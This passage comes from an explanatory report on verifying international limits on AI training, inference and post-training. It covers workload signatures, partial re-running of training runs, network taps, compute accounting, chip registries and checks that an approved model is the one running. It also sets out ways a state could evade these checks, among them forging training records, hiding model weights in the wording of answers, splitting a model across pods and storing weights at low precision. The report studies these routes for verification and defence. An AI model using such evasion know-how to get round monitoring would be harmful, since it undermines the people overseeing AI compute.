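Under the proposed remedy, inspectors briefly look at the code while recording the chips' power use and network traffic. This record serves as a signature for one job, such as running a particular Llama model on 128 H100s. Inspectors ask to see the code again only if later readings stop matching the signature.

This directly addresses the first of the two problems, since the classifier learns from the same chips and software it will later monitor. It also makes deception harder, because a cheating state would have to disguise training as one particular approved job rather than as inference in general. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because earlier classifiers worked well, but those classifiers weren't tested against an opponent either.

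The method protects the questions a model is asked better than it protects the code that runs the model. The measurements probably look much the same whether the model is answering questions about sport or about cybersecurity, so inspectors could record the signature while it worked on harmless questions and never see the sensitive ones. They would still see the code, and they would have to confirm that the chips were actually running it, which is difficult.

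It is also unclear how similar two runs of the same job would look, or how different two jobs would have to be before they needed separate signatures. A forbidden job could go undetected if inspectors allow a lot of variation, but they will keep getting false alarms if they allow very little.

Scher and Thiergart expect most AI chips to be running fairly few popular models, so inspectors might not need many signatures. But they would need a new signature whenever the operator introduced a job that looked different from the approved ones. A company that changed its models or software every few weeks could have to show inspectors its code just as often.

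## How much unaccounted computing can each goal tolerate?

Some AI chips need fast links, and some run jobs that change too often for a stored signature to stay useful. Their operator can still declare what each chip did and let the verifier confirm it. No verifier can confirm everything, so some chip time will remain unexplained. Whether this matters depends on the policy goal, because one rule may take a hundred times as much computing to break as another.

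### Repeating part of a training run

A verifier could confirm a declared training run by repeating all of it, but that would cost as much as the original. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed repeating only small parts. (Chinchilla is a language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train.) The procedure has five steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The owner keeps the copy. The firmware also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data, and stores it where the owner can't edit it.
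2. The owner keeps a record of each training run. It contains the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, and copies of all the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. At first the verifier receives only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a list of everything the owner has. They check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
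4. For each hash, the owner has to produce a training record that leads to those weights. On machines that both sides trust, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the owner's.
5. If the record passes, the verifier uses the same machines to check whether the run obeyed the rule.

The copying has to happen at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Small hardware variations add up, so the repeated training won't match the original exactly, and the verifier accepts a small difference. One chip usually holds only a slice of a large model, but that slice still contains millions or billions of numbers, and a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

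Inspectors have to see the chips in person because an owner with unlimited time can probably defeat a chip's built-in security, but most such attacks leave physical damage that is hard to hide. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the building can send the chips chosen for inspection to a neutral site.

Partial re-running can establish more than the size of a run. The record also shows which data the developer used and how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and the verifier can test the finished model. However, the owner has to bring its most valuable secrets into the trusted cluster, which has no outside connection and reports only whether the run passed. The owner also has to keep records of small training runs, because a slice of weights doesn't show how large a run it came from.

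### How many chips do inspectors need to see?

Inspectors only have to find one chip that took part in a forbidden run, so a larger run is easier to catch. Shavit assumes that each chip saves its weights about once every ten days and that the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. For a large owner, Shavit's formula then comes to roughly:

inspections per year ≈ 2.4 × (FLOP the owner's chips could perform in a year) ÷ (FLOP in the smallest run to catch)

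| Smallest run to catch | Inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year for 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 24,300 | 2.43 million |

Weights saved before a run crosses the limit aren't evidence of a violation, so the calculation applies to runs that reach at least twice the limit. A verifier who wants to catch smaller violations has to tolerate less unaccounted computing.

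For a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that requires about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Random inspections work well for a limit that high, but by the same formula a limit of 10²³ FLOP would require about 23,000 inspectors, who would have to examine every chip in the world more than twice a year, which is impractical.

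### Could the owner fake the record?

Shavit left this problem unsolved. The procedure builds on proof of learning, an older method that lets developers show they trained a particular model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool that method. A government hiding a forbidden run would be harder to guard against, since it knows the true record and might spend more on forging a record than on the run itself.

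An owner might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. The verifier can easily prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights produced by a known random number generator. Forgery would be harder still if the owner committed to the data and settings before training, when nobody can know what the saved weights will be.

Baker and colleagues collect further tests that a forged record would have to pass. The weights shouldn't jump between checkpoints, because a jump might mean that somebody had joined two runs. A model also tends to remember the data it has just seen, so the verifier can test whether each checkpoint remembers the right data. Experiments support some of these tests, but few experiments have been done, and somebody could still invent a new attack. A developer also can't fix the data in advance for reinforcement learning in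 which the model generates its own training data.

The owner's code could also be written to deceive. For example, a program presented as training might only copy finished weights hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the program into parts with fixed roles, where one part measures the model's error, another calculates the corrections and another applies them. The verifier could then replace the part that calculates the corrections with its own version and check whether the results agree.

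Re-running also requires a cluster that both sides trust, and rival great powers have no such cluster. Scher and Thiergart point out that any company that helped make its chips could have built in a secret weakness. The verifier could imitate the owner's chips in software on its own machines, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the real chips. Cankaya and colleagues describe a cheaper option, which is to use the same kind of chip without trusting it and control all information that goes in or out.

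In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes its V4 model's calculations exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. If the verifier can demand an exact match, a forger has less room to hide changes among the small differences a looser test would allow.

### Recording the traffic instead

The weights a chip saves are good evidence only if nobody has tampered with the chip. Baker and colleagues therefore consider network taps, separate devices that copy the data passing between chips or servers. A tap between servers might receive 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. The links between individual chips are about ten times as fast, which makes them even harder to tap. Nobody yet knows how to prove, even from good samples, that a cluster ran only the declared code.

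In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed putting the tap on the lines between a cluster and the outside world, where much less data passes. Their device hashes the contents of all the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the owner stores the traffic. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the owner has to bring the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation that supposedly produced it. The owner could still train a secret model inside the cluster, but would have trouble getting it out.

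The device also has to block hidden messages. The owner could choose parts of each data packet freely, so the device replaces those parts with random numbers that both sides helped generate. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule so their timing reveals as little as possible. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's components, so neither has to trust a processor that the other might have altered.

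The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. A model often has several acceptable next words, and an owner could encode secret data in the choice between them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token even when the verifier repeats the work. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. By the same estimate, 10,000 chips would need about five weeks to leak a 405-billion-parameter model. Making the calculations exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage.

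Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet built the device, though they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would also need guards or inspectors to make sure the cluster had no other connection.

This design suits a limit on training better than a limit on use. To run a large model elsewhere, its owner has to move hundreds of gigabytes of weights out of the building. But the owner might run a secret model inside the building, and the answer to an important military question could be a few bytes long.

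### How many records should the verifier check?

Suppose a fraction *f* of the owner's records are false, and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest record, so:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the records are false, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. If 1% are false, it takes 299 checks, and for 0.1% it takes about 3,000. The total number of records hardly matters, so for a given percentage of false records, a huge cluster needs about as many checks as a small one.

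The formula assumes that each record covers about the same amount of computing. Otherwise, the verifier might check 59 small jobs and miss an enormous one. The formula also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If a good forgery passes half the time, the verifier needs 119 checks instead of 59 to find fraud in 5% of the records.

A rule usually limits an amount of computing rather than a percentage, so low limits take more checks to verify. Hiding 10²³ FLOP among 10²⁵ FLOP of declared work requires false records for 1% of that work. Hiding the same amount among 10²⁶ FLOP requires false records for only 0.1%, so the verifier has to make ten times as many checks.

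### Adding up the chip time

Even if every declared job is genuine, the owner may have done something else as well. Compute accounting is meant to catch this, but it is harder than it sounds, because a chip's useful output can be anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of its theoretical maximum, depending on the job and how well engineers have set it up. Baker and colleagues describe three methods, which verifiers could partly combine:

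- Count the hours the chips were running and calculate how many hours the declared jobs would have needed if they had run efficiently.
- Estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use and limit how many repeated operations the owner may claim.
- Compare each chip's pattern of power use or traffic with the pattern its declared job should produce.

In Scher and Thiergart's example of recomputation, a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP really used 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier counts chip-hours and assumes that a good engineer would get 40% of the maximum from a chip capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the declared run should take about 6.9 million chip-hours. An owner who used 10.4 million would have to explain the other 3.5 million. The verifier would catch a cheat this way, but would also accuse an honest developer whose software was slow. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could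 help honest owners become more efficient, perhaps for a fee, since the owners would save money.

With the second method, the verifier can use the formulas for a dense model to judge how much recomputation is plausible. Repeating the entire forward pass once raises the total from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8, or 1.33 times the original. A claim of 1.5 times would need further explanation. But an owner who only pretended to recompute could still hide other computing equal to up to a third of the declared run, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The verifier could forbid recomputation, but this would make training considerably less efficient. Running a model normally involves no recomputation, so this method fits inference better than training.

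The third method could fail if someone fit a job into fewer chip-hours without changing its pattern. An owner can also pad its declarations with calculations that don't affect the result, which Baker and colleagues think may be especially hard to detect.

The margin of error is likely to be several per cent. If the verifier thinks 40% is the best possible efficiency but the owner secretly reaches 42%, the owner frees about 5% of its chip time for other work. Weather also affects training speed, which varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3.

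### An example with 10,000 chips

The following calculation is only an illustration, not a published estimate. A company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and gets 40% of that in practice. In 30 days they perform:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company accounts for 95% of this to the verifier's satisfaction. The unexplained 5% is about 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to 500 of the chips running for the whole month. The table compares this amount with several goals. The 10²³ FLOP limit for post-training is illustrative here, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues uses the same number.

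| Goal | What a month's unexplained 5% could do | Largest unexplained share if the limit must hold for a year |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | One twentieth of the limit; reaches it in about 19 months | 8% |
| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Half the limit; reaches it in about 2 months | 0.8% |
| No post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Five times the limit; reaches it in about 6 days | 0.08% |
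| No unapproved use of a 405-billion-parameter model | Process roughly 640 billion tokens | Depends on how much use is dangerous |

A verifier who can account for 95% of the chip time has nearly enough evidence for the highest training limit, but that evidence is almost useless for the post-training limit, which allows an error much smaller than the daily variation Meta noticed. Better accounting alone is unlikely to reduce the unexplained share that far. The verifier would need a way to rule out post-training directly or to see what each chip was doing.

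The inference figure is on the high side because it is based on the chips' efficiency in training, and chips are usually less efficient when a model generates its answer one token at a time. At the speeds Meta reported for its 405-billion-parameter model, 500 chips could still process about 405 billion input tokens in a month or generate about 81 billion output tokens.

How the unexplained time is distributed also matters. Five hundred chips that are free all month could train a model together. If the missing 5% is instead made up of scattered minutes on all 10,000 chips, a training run would be much harder to organise. Answering questions would still be easy, because each answer is a separate job that needs only a small group of chips able to hold the model.

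The acceptable percentage of unaccounted computing falls as the owner gets bigger. An owner with 100,000 chips could use an unexplained 5% to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months instead of 19. A government that answers for a million chips could do so in about six days. A treaty that required everyone to account for 95% of their chip time would therefore be strictest for the smallest owners, who could do the least with the remaining 5%.

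### Chips that nobody declared

Perfect accounting for known chips achieves little if the owner has others in a secret building. How large that building must be to matter depends on the goal, as does the acceptable error. The next table uses the same kind of chip and supposes that a government removes just enough of a million registered chips to break a rule within a year. It also gives the number of random checks inspectors would need for a 95% chance of noticing that any are missing.

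| Rule | Hidden chips needed | Approximate power | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 1 megawatt | 3,700 |
| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 100 kilowatts | 37,000 |
| No post-training above 10²³ FLOP | 8 | 10 kilowatts | over 300,000 |
| No use of a 405-billion-parameter model | 16 | 20 kilowatts | over 170,000 |

Eight chips could post-train only a fairly small model, since Meta needed 16 just to run its 405-billion-parameter model. A pod of 128 chips could hold a much larger model and would reach the post-training limit in about three weeks.

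Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should mainly follow chips rather than search for suspicious buildings. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres already had more than 10 megawatts available. A government could also power a site less conspicuously with naval reactors, of which the United States has at least 100, each able to produce tens of megawatts or more. Computing per watt was also growing about 1.6-fold a year, so after two years the same computing would need only about 2.3 megawatts.

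At lower limits, electricity use is even less help. A hundred H100s use about 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use at least that much. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 100 kilowatts.

Searching for data centres also disrupts many people who have nothing to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, and some data centres hold classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would look for AI chips anyway, so it makes sense to track the chips from the start. Satellite images and other intelligence are still useful, especially against a government that has already slipped chips past inspectors.

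### Keeping track of the chips

A registry would list each chip's owner and location. Shavit suggests starting it at the factory and recording every transfer until the chip reaches its final owner. If a chip or an unfinished part disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report resales and broken chips, and an owner who claimed to have lost a large number would face an investigation. The random inspections for partial re-running could also test the registry, since inspectors already have to find particular serial numbers.

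Inspectors may not visit often enough to notice if somebody removes chips and returns them a few weeks later. Scher and Thiergart would therefore add cameras and jointly monitored exits, for which the START nuclear treaty offers a precedent. They also suggest moving chips into fewer buildings. Universities and small companies could still own chips, perhaps with tax incentives to keep them in a large shared data centre.

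Inspectors could also locate chips remotely by timing their responses to distant servers. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within a 10-millisecond round trip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, and responses to several servers narrow down the area. This could show that a chip had left the country, but probably not that it had moved across town. The chip also has to be connected to the internet, which an owner doing sensitive work might not allow.

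The harder problem is protecting the secret key that identifies which chip answered. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that H100s already had such keys, but doubted the keys could withstand attacks by a great power. They expected more secure chips to take at least two years. A separate secure processor for existing chips might take one or two years to develop, plus another year to manufacture and install.

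Researchers hadn't settled this by 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically possible to track every new chip, because so few factories make them, but they call the available solutions unfinished and rely on a 2024 design for location checks. Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 survey of ways to make sure nobody tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. The survey found that no single technique was good enough against a highly capable opponent.

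## What changes when the goal is to restrict inference

A government could obey a limit on training and still use its existing models for anything, including cyberattacks and AI research. Its rivals might therefore want to restrict inference too. But "a limit on inference" can mean at least four different rules, and a verifier with good evidence about one may know nothing about the others.

### Four rules that are easy to confuse

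| Rule | What the verifier has to see | What it can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved models may run | Which model each job used, and that no job is missing from the record | What users asked |
| No model above a set size may run | How much memory the chips can share over fast links | Which model is running and what users asked |
| Total use of a model may not exceed a cap | How many tokens every copy processed | What users asked |
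| Nobody may use a model for certain purposes | Prompts and answers, and sometimes who asked and why | Very little |

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* separates rules about which models may run from rules about what they may be used for. The working paper's example agreement has a list of approved models, which also covers the developer's internal use, and a list of banned uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Someone can break either rule while following the other, for example by using an approved model to help write ransomware or an unapproved one to translate a recipe.

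Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is the secret use of an approved model for something on the banned list, because it runs on a declared chip at the declared time. A verifier who could catch this by rerunning jobs and accounting for all network traffic should also be able to catch unapproved models and secret training. Cankaya therefore wants a record that identifies every forward pass, and considers totals such as training FLOP or the share of computing that goes to inference too coarse. Governments that only wanted a size limit wouldn't have to meet this demanding standard.

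Counting FLOP isn't enough to verify a cap on total use, even though such a cap looks much like a compute threshold. The 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP that produce one token from a 405-billion-parameter model would produce ten tokens from a model a tenth of the size. The verifier has to know which model was running and add up the use of every copy.

### Keeping track of every copy

Scher and Thiergart set two conditions for verifying any rule about how a state uses a model: the verifier must know about every running copy, and every known copy must have the agreed oversight. Even if the filters on all declared copies work perfectly, the owner can still break the rule by running an undeclared copy without one.

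The approach they find most promising is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres. Developers already have reasons to protect their weights from theft, but under a treaty the likely thief is the government that controls the building. The security therefore has to hold against insiders, and the other side has to be able to confirm that it does. Occasional visits won't be enough, because the weights only have to leak once and, as Ansari points out, inspections can't provide continuous monitoring.

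Since answers are tiny compared with weights, a data centre can also limit how fast data leaves. This limit has to be stricter than one meant to prevent joint training. If sending an update takes ten hours, a training run that needs thousands of updates becomes impractical, but a thief only has to send the weights once. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress weights to about 1 bit per parameter and repair the damage with more training. A 405-billion-parameter model would then be about 51 GB instead of 810 GB. At the rate of leakage that Cankaya and colleagues estimated for 10,000 chips, smuggling out the weights by hiding them in the wording of the model's answers would take a little over two days instead of five weeks.

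A developer could restrict which chips can run a model by encrypting its weights with an approved chip's public key. Only the private key inside that chip can decrypt them, so the weights could be transferred but would be useless on other chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for FlexHEGs in which the chips would also enforce agreed safeguards. One country could then give another permanent, private use of its model without letting it copy or change the model or remove the safeguards. But anyone who extracts the private key can decrypt the weights and run them on any suitable hardware, so Scher and Thiergart think the chips would need substantial hardening against physical attack.

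They also mention a more speculative idea. A monitored data centre could keep one layer of the model and do that layer's share of every calculation, while the other layers ran anywhere, even in secret buildings, so nobody could get an answer without contacting the centre. However, the owner might train a replacement for the missing layer, and every permitted use would give it another example of what the layer does. The centre would receive activations rather than readable text, so the owner would have to submit its prompts and answers separately, and the centre would re-run a few to check that they matched.

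Governments that can't track the weights could try to control the chips instead. If nearly all AI chips had FlexHEGs, these could block unapproved models from running. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this would take two to six years, and they doubt it could provide strong guarantees, because some chips would escape the system. Controlling all the suitable hardware may be feasible, though very difficult, if a model needs more than 64 leading AI chips. They think control is probably infeasible for a model that runs on consumer hardware, unless it runs so slowly there that only data-centre chips are practical.

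### Is the running model the one that passed the tests?

A list of approved models is useful only if the verifier can recognise them, preferably without seeing their weights. This is a natural job for hashes:

1. During the safety tests, the chip loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that is supposed to keep out even the chip's owner.
2. The chip hashes the weights and the code that runs them, and signs the hash with its private key.
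3. The chip does the same thing when the model is in use, and an inspector compares the two hashes.
4. To connect the model to a declared training run, the verifier repeats the end of that run and hashes the weights it produces.

The hashes match only if the models are identical, which makes it hard to substitute a weaker model during the tests. But a harmless update also changes the hash, as does storing a copy at lower precision. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. A signed record of every change might show that the running model differs only slightly from the tested one, but governments would still have to agree on how much change requires a new test.

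In 2024, the sealed-off environment on Nvidia's H100 worked only for jobs on a single chip, which has far too little memory for a 405-billion-parameter model. According to Petrie and colleagues, Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support jobs on several chips. Supporting several chips won't protect the environment against advanced physical attacks, which Nvidia didn't design it to withstand. A state that owns the chips can attack them in its own laboratories.

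### Checking answers despite rounding errors

The verifier can avoid relying on the owner's chips by repeating a sample of the model's answers on machines it trusts, but the answers may not match even when the owner is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chip is handling together. A tiny difference can make the model choose a different word, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its top-rated token, and gave 80 different answers. Requiring identical text would therefore lead the verifier to accuse honest operators, while accepting any plausible text would leave a lot of room for cheating.

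*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations instead of words. Once every 32 tokens, the operator records the 128 largest values in the model's final activations, because rounding affects large values least. Each record takes 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model, which is much faster than generating the text, and compares the values. The method rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in rough magnitude.

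In the experiments, honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 such differences. Using a different model caused at least 125, and a hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer caused at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests. Recording the values took about 0.26 milliseconds per token. Ong and colleagues expect the method to have more trouble with 8-bit copies and slightly fine-tuned models.

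A more serious gap appears if only approved models may run. An operator could generate an answer with a forbidden model, then pass the text through the approved one to produce the right activations. This costs more than running the approved model alone, which would deter a company trying to save money but might not deter a government.

Karvonen and colleagues close most of this gap by checking how the model chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and verifier use the same random seed, they get the same noise, so the verifier can work out which token the declared model should have picked. When the operator's token is different, the verifier measures how far its total falls below that of the expected token, and averages the shortfall over many tokens.

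The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, each in nine configurations, with about a million output tokens per configuration. Honest operators and the verifier agreed on over 98% of tokens. With the false alarm rate held to 1%, about 300 tokens were enough to tell a 4-bit copy from the 16-bit original almost perfectly. It took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that an operator had compressed only the model's working memory to 8 bits. The operator doesn't have to record anything extra, and the verifier needs only one pass through each answer.

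The smallest change tested, a slight increase in the randomness of the answers, was hard to detect in the 30-billion-parameter model when the verifier allowed for several types of chip. It became detectable when the verifier used the same type of chip as the operator. *IMMACULATE* (2026) takes a related approach, measuring how far each answer is from an idealised run at full precision. Rounding errors from an honest run should follow a predictable pattern, while a substituted model should produce much larger differences.

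A false alarm rate of 1% is fine for a customer checking a supplier, but a treaty verifier that tested 10,000 honest batches would get about 100 false alarms. The verifier could retest the flagged batches with more tokens. However, Cankaya's system overview warns that a mismatch could also come from a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping a bit, so governments should agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

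### Making the match exact

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that verifiers don't have to tolerate rounding differences at all. When the type of chip, software and settings stayed the same, repeated runs were identical to the last bit. The exceptions were some low-precision models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. To make an answer reproducible, the operator has to record:

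- the type of chip
- the exact weights, at the precision in use
- how it divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, and in a test on a small model with 4 billion parameters, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program doesn't yet handle mixtures of experts, the design most frontier models use, although real chips gave repeatable results for most of the mixture-of-experts models Cankaya tried.

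Checking 3,200 random exchanges gives a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records. Cankaya estimates that checking that many each day would take about three server processors, or at least 30 with the extra work of imitating the chips, assuming a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and exchanges of 6,000 tokens. This is very little hardware, but the method works against widespread misreporting rather than rare violations. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 330 million exchanges of that length. A single false record among them would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in the sample.

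Rounding errors can also help the verifier detect undeclared requests. If the operator runs one alongside the declared requests, the number of requests changes, which may alter the last few bits of the declared answers. The effect disappeared when the chips were reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The software for DeepSeek's V4 model removes the effect completely, which makes V4's answers easy to reproduce but extra requests harder to notice. Developers also have other reasons to want repeatable results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents software that makes a large part of the calculation identical on three generations of Nvidia chips. A treaty might have to specify which software operators may use.

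All these checks require a trusted machine that holds a copy of the weights. A cryptographic proof could remove that requirement. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided one run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 pieces. The operator commits to the results at every boundary between pieces before learning which pieces it has to prove. Proving five pieces, three of them chosen at random, took 21 minutes. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights.

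A single false piece in the middle had only a 1.9% chance of being one of the three checked, so a verifier would need about 160 audits for a 95% chance of catching an operator who kept cheating in the same place. The proof also applies to a version of the model converted to simpler arithmetic. In Lim and Yong's tests, a converted model had the same most likely next token as the ordinary one only 85% of the time. A government would presumably also insist that the proof keep the weights secret, which their current software doesn't guarantee.

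### Watching what people use a model for

An operator could pass all of these tests while its approved model was used to plan a cyberattack. To enforce a ban on certain uses, a person or a program has to read the prompts and answers.

Scher and Thiergart suggest classifiers, small models that flag prohibited content, similar to the filters AI companies already use. Country A would write a classifier, and country B would have to run it in its own data centres. The classifier would output only "permitted" or "not permitted", so A couldn't read B's conversations. Ideally, B couldn't see how the classifier worked or what its results were, because B could otherwise keep rewording a request until it passed. A multinational committee could examine flagged content on computers with no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years and that the running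 cost would be below 10% of the cost of inference.

The classifier can miss most violations and still be useful, because a serious project would probably need many requests. If it caught only 1% of violating requests, it would have a 95% chance of flagging a project that made 300 of them. This assumes its misses are independent, which they may not be if the operator finds a style of request that always passes.

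False alarms could be a bigger problem. With 330 million exchanges a day, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would send the committee 33,000 false alarms a day. The flagged exchanges would often be sensitive, so a government might object to showing even innocent ones to foreigners.

The wording of the ban makes a big difference. Scher and Thiergart note that cybersecurity use in general is easier to recognise than offensive cyber operations. But a ban on all cybersecurity use would also stop people from using AI to fix security flaws. An operator could also divide a banned project into questions that each look harmless.

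The verifier has to know that the classifier is running. Under one proposal, a secure processor would sign each batch of requests after the classifier has checked it, and the AI chips would refuse unsigned batches. That would probably require more secure chips. Alternatively, a mutually trusted data centre could repeat a sample of the classifier's decisions. Governments could also look for the effects of banned uses, such as unexplained economic growth. Scher and Thiergart warn that this may not reveal AI research or cyber operations, two of the uses a rival would probably worry about most.

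### Limiting the size of the model by limiting the pod

A limit on model size can be checked without reading anyone's conversations. A chip needs quick access to a model's weights, so a large model has to be spread over several chips with fast links between them. If the operator divides its chips into small pods with only slow links to the outside, a model too big for one pod runs very slowly. Scher and Thiergart give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which doesn't fit on eight H100s at 16 bits per parameter. They suggest that an operator with pods of four H100s could argue that it isn't running large models.

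Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so eight have 640 GB and four have 320 GB. The table includes only the memory for the weights, but running the model also takes memory for the text it is processing.

| Precision | Memory for 405 billion parameters | Fits on eight chips? | Fits on four chips? | Largest model that fits on four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 810 GB | No | No | 160 billion parameters |
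| 8 bits | 405 GB | Yes | No | 320 billion |
| 4 bits | about 203 GB | Yes | Yes | 640 billion |

The limit therefore depends on how many bits the operator uses to store each weight. At 4 bits, a pod of four chips can hold the same 405-billion-parameter model that doesn't fit on eight chips at 16 bits, with about 117 GB to spare. The model's answers may be somewhat worse, but a state that wanted to cheat might accept that.

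A rule against low-precision arithmetic wouldn't reliably stop an operator from fitting a larger model into a pod by storing its weights at 4 bits. The operator can convert the weights to 16 bits just before each calculation, so the arithmetic looks normal. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows restrictions on the precision of a chip's operations, but their purpose is to distinguish AI from other work. A safer rule would assume storage at 4 bits or less and define a pod by its total memory. To exclude the 405-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, a pod would need less than about 203 GB, or at most two H100s. That limit would also exclude many ordinary models stored at 16 bits. If newer chips have more memory, the pod would have to contain even fewer of them.

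An operator can also split a model between pods. At 8 bits, the 405-billion-parameter model fits on two pods of four chips. For every token, one pod has to send the other about 33 KB of activations, which takes about a quarter of a second at the 1-megabit-per-second cap that Scher and Thiergart proposed for training. Excluding computation time, the pods would need 24 minutes to read a 5,400-token prompt and under three minutes to write a 600-token answer. This is too slow for a chatbot with millions of customers but acceptable for someone with one important question. A hundredfold slowdown can stretch training from months to decades but may delay a single answer by only minutes or hours.

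Even a reliable limit on model size wouldn't necessarily limit capability, since small models keep improving and can be run for longer on a problem.

### Small-scale use and downloadable models

Baker and colleagues limit their methods to workloads that use thousands of chips for months, which excludes much inference. At the speed Meta reported for its 405-billion-parameter model, 16 H100s could generate about 86 million tokens a day, or 144,000 answers of 600 tokens. Someone with a hidden server of that size could therefore break a ban on the model many thousands of times a day.

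The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. This exemption is reasonable for a limit on training, since 16 chips would need years to reach the amount of training compute the treaty bans. But their combined 1,280 GB of memory is enough to hold a model with about 2.5 trillion parameters at 4 bits. Someone with several exempt servers can also put a copy of the model on each and divide the queries among them, without any fast link between servers that an inspector could look for. Lowering the exemption would help restrict the largest models, but it would require monitoring of many more universities and small companies, and it wouldn't affect models that run on a laptop.

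If anyone can download a model's weights, the verifier can no longer know about every copy. Encrypting the original or keeping it in a guarded building does not restrict inference on the other copies. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year, so even if governments confine a closed model to a few sites, an equally capable model might soon be available to download.

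Downloadable models do make some checks easier, because the verifier can use its own copy to test a data centre's answers and the operator doesn't have to reveal any secret weights. Governments could therefore still enforce rules on large monitored sites, such as requiring a classifier whenever a downloadable model runs there. Such rules would make it harder to use the model for millions of tasks at once, but would do little about a group that needed only one server.

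To keep a future model under control everywhere, an agreement would have to restrict the publication of its weights as well as inference. The restriction on publication would have to take effect before the developer released the model, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

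## What changes when the goal is to restrict post-training

A government that can't train a large new model, and may only run approved ones, could still change a model it already has. Post-training can teach a general model a particular skill, such as finding security flaws, or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. With enough computing power, it can also improve the model at a wide range of tasks. The smallest of these jobs fall within a verifier's margin of error, and the largest look much like answering customers' questions. Limiting post-training therefore shares some difficulties with limiting training and some with limiting inference.

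### A very small job and a very large one

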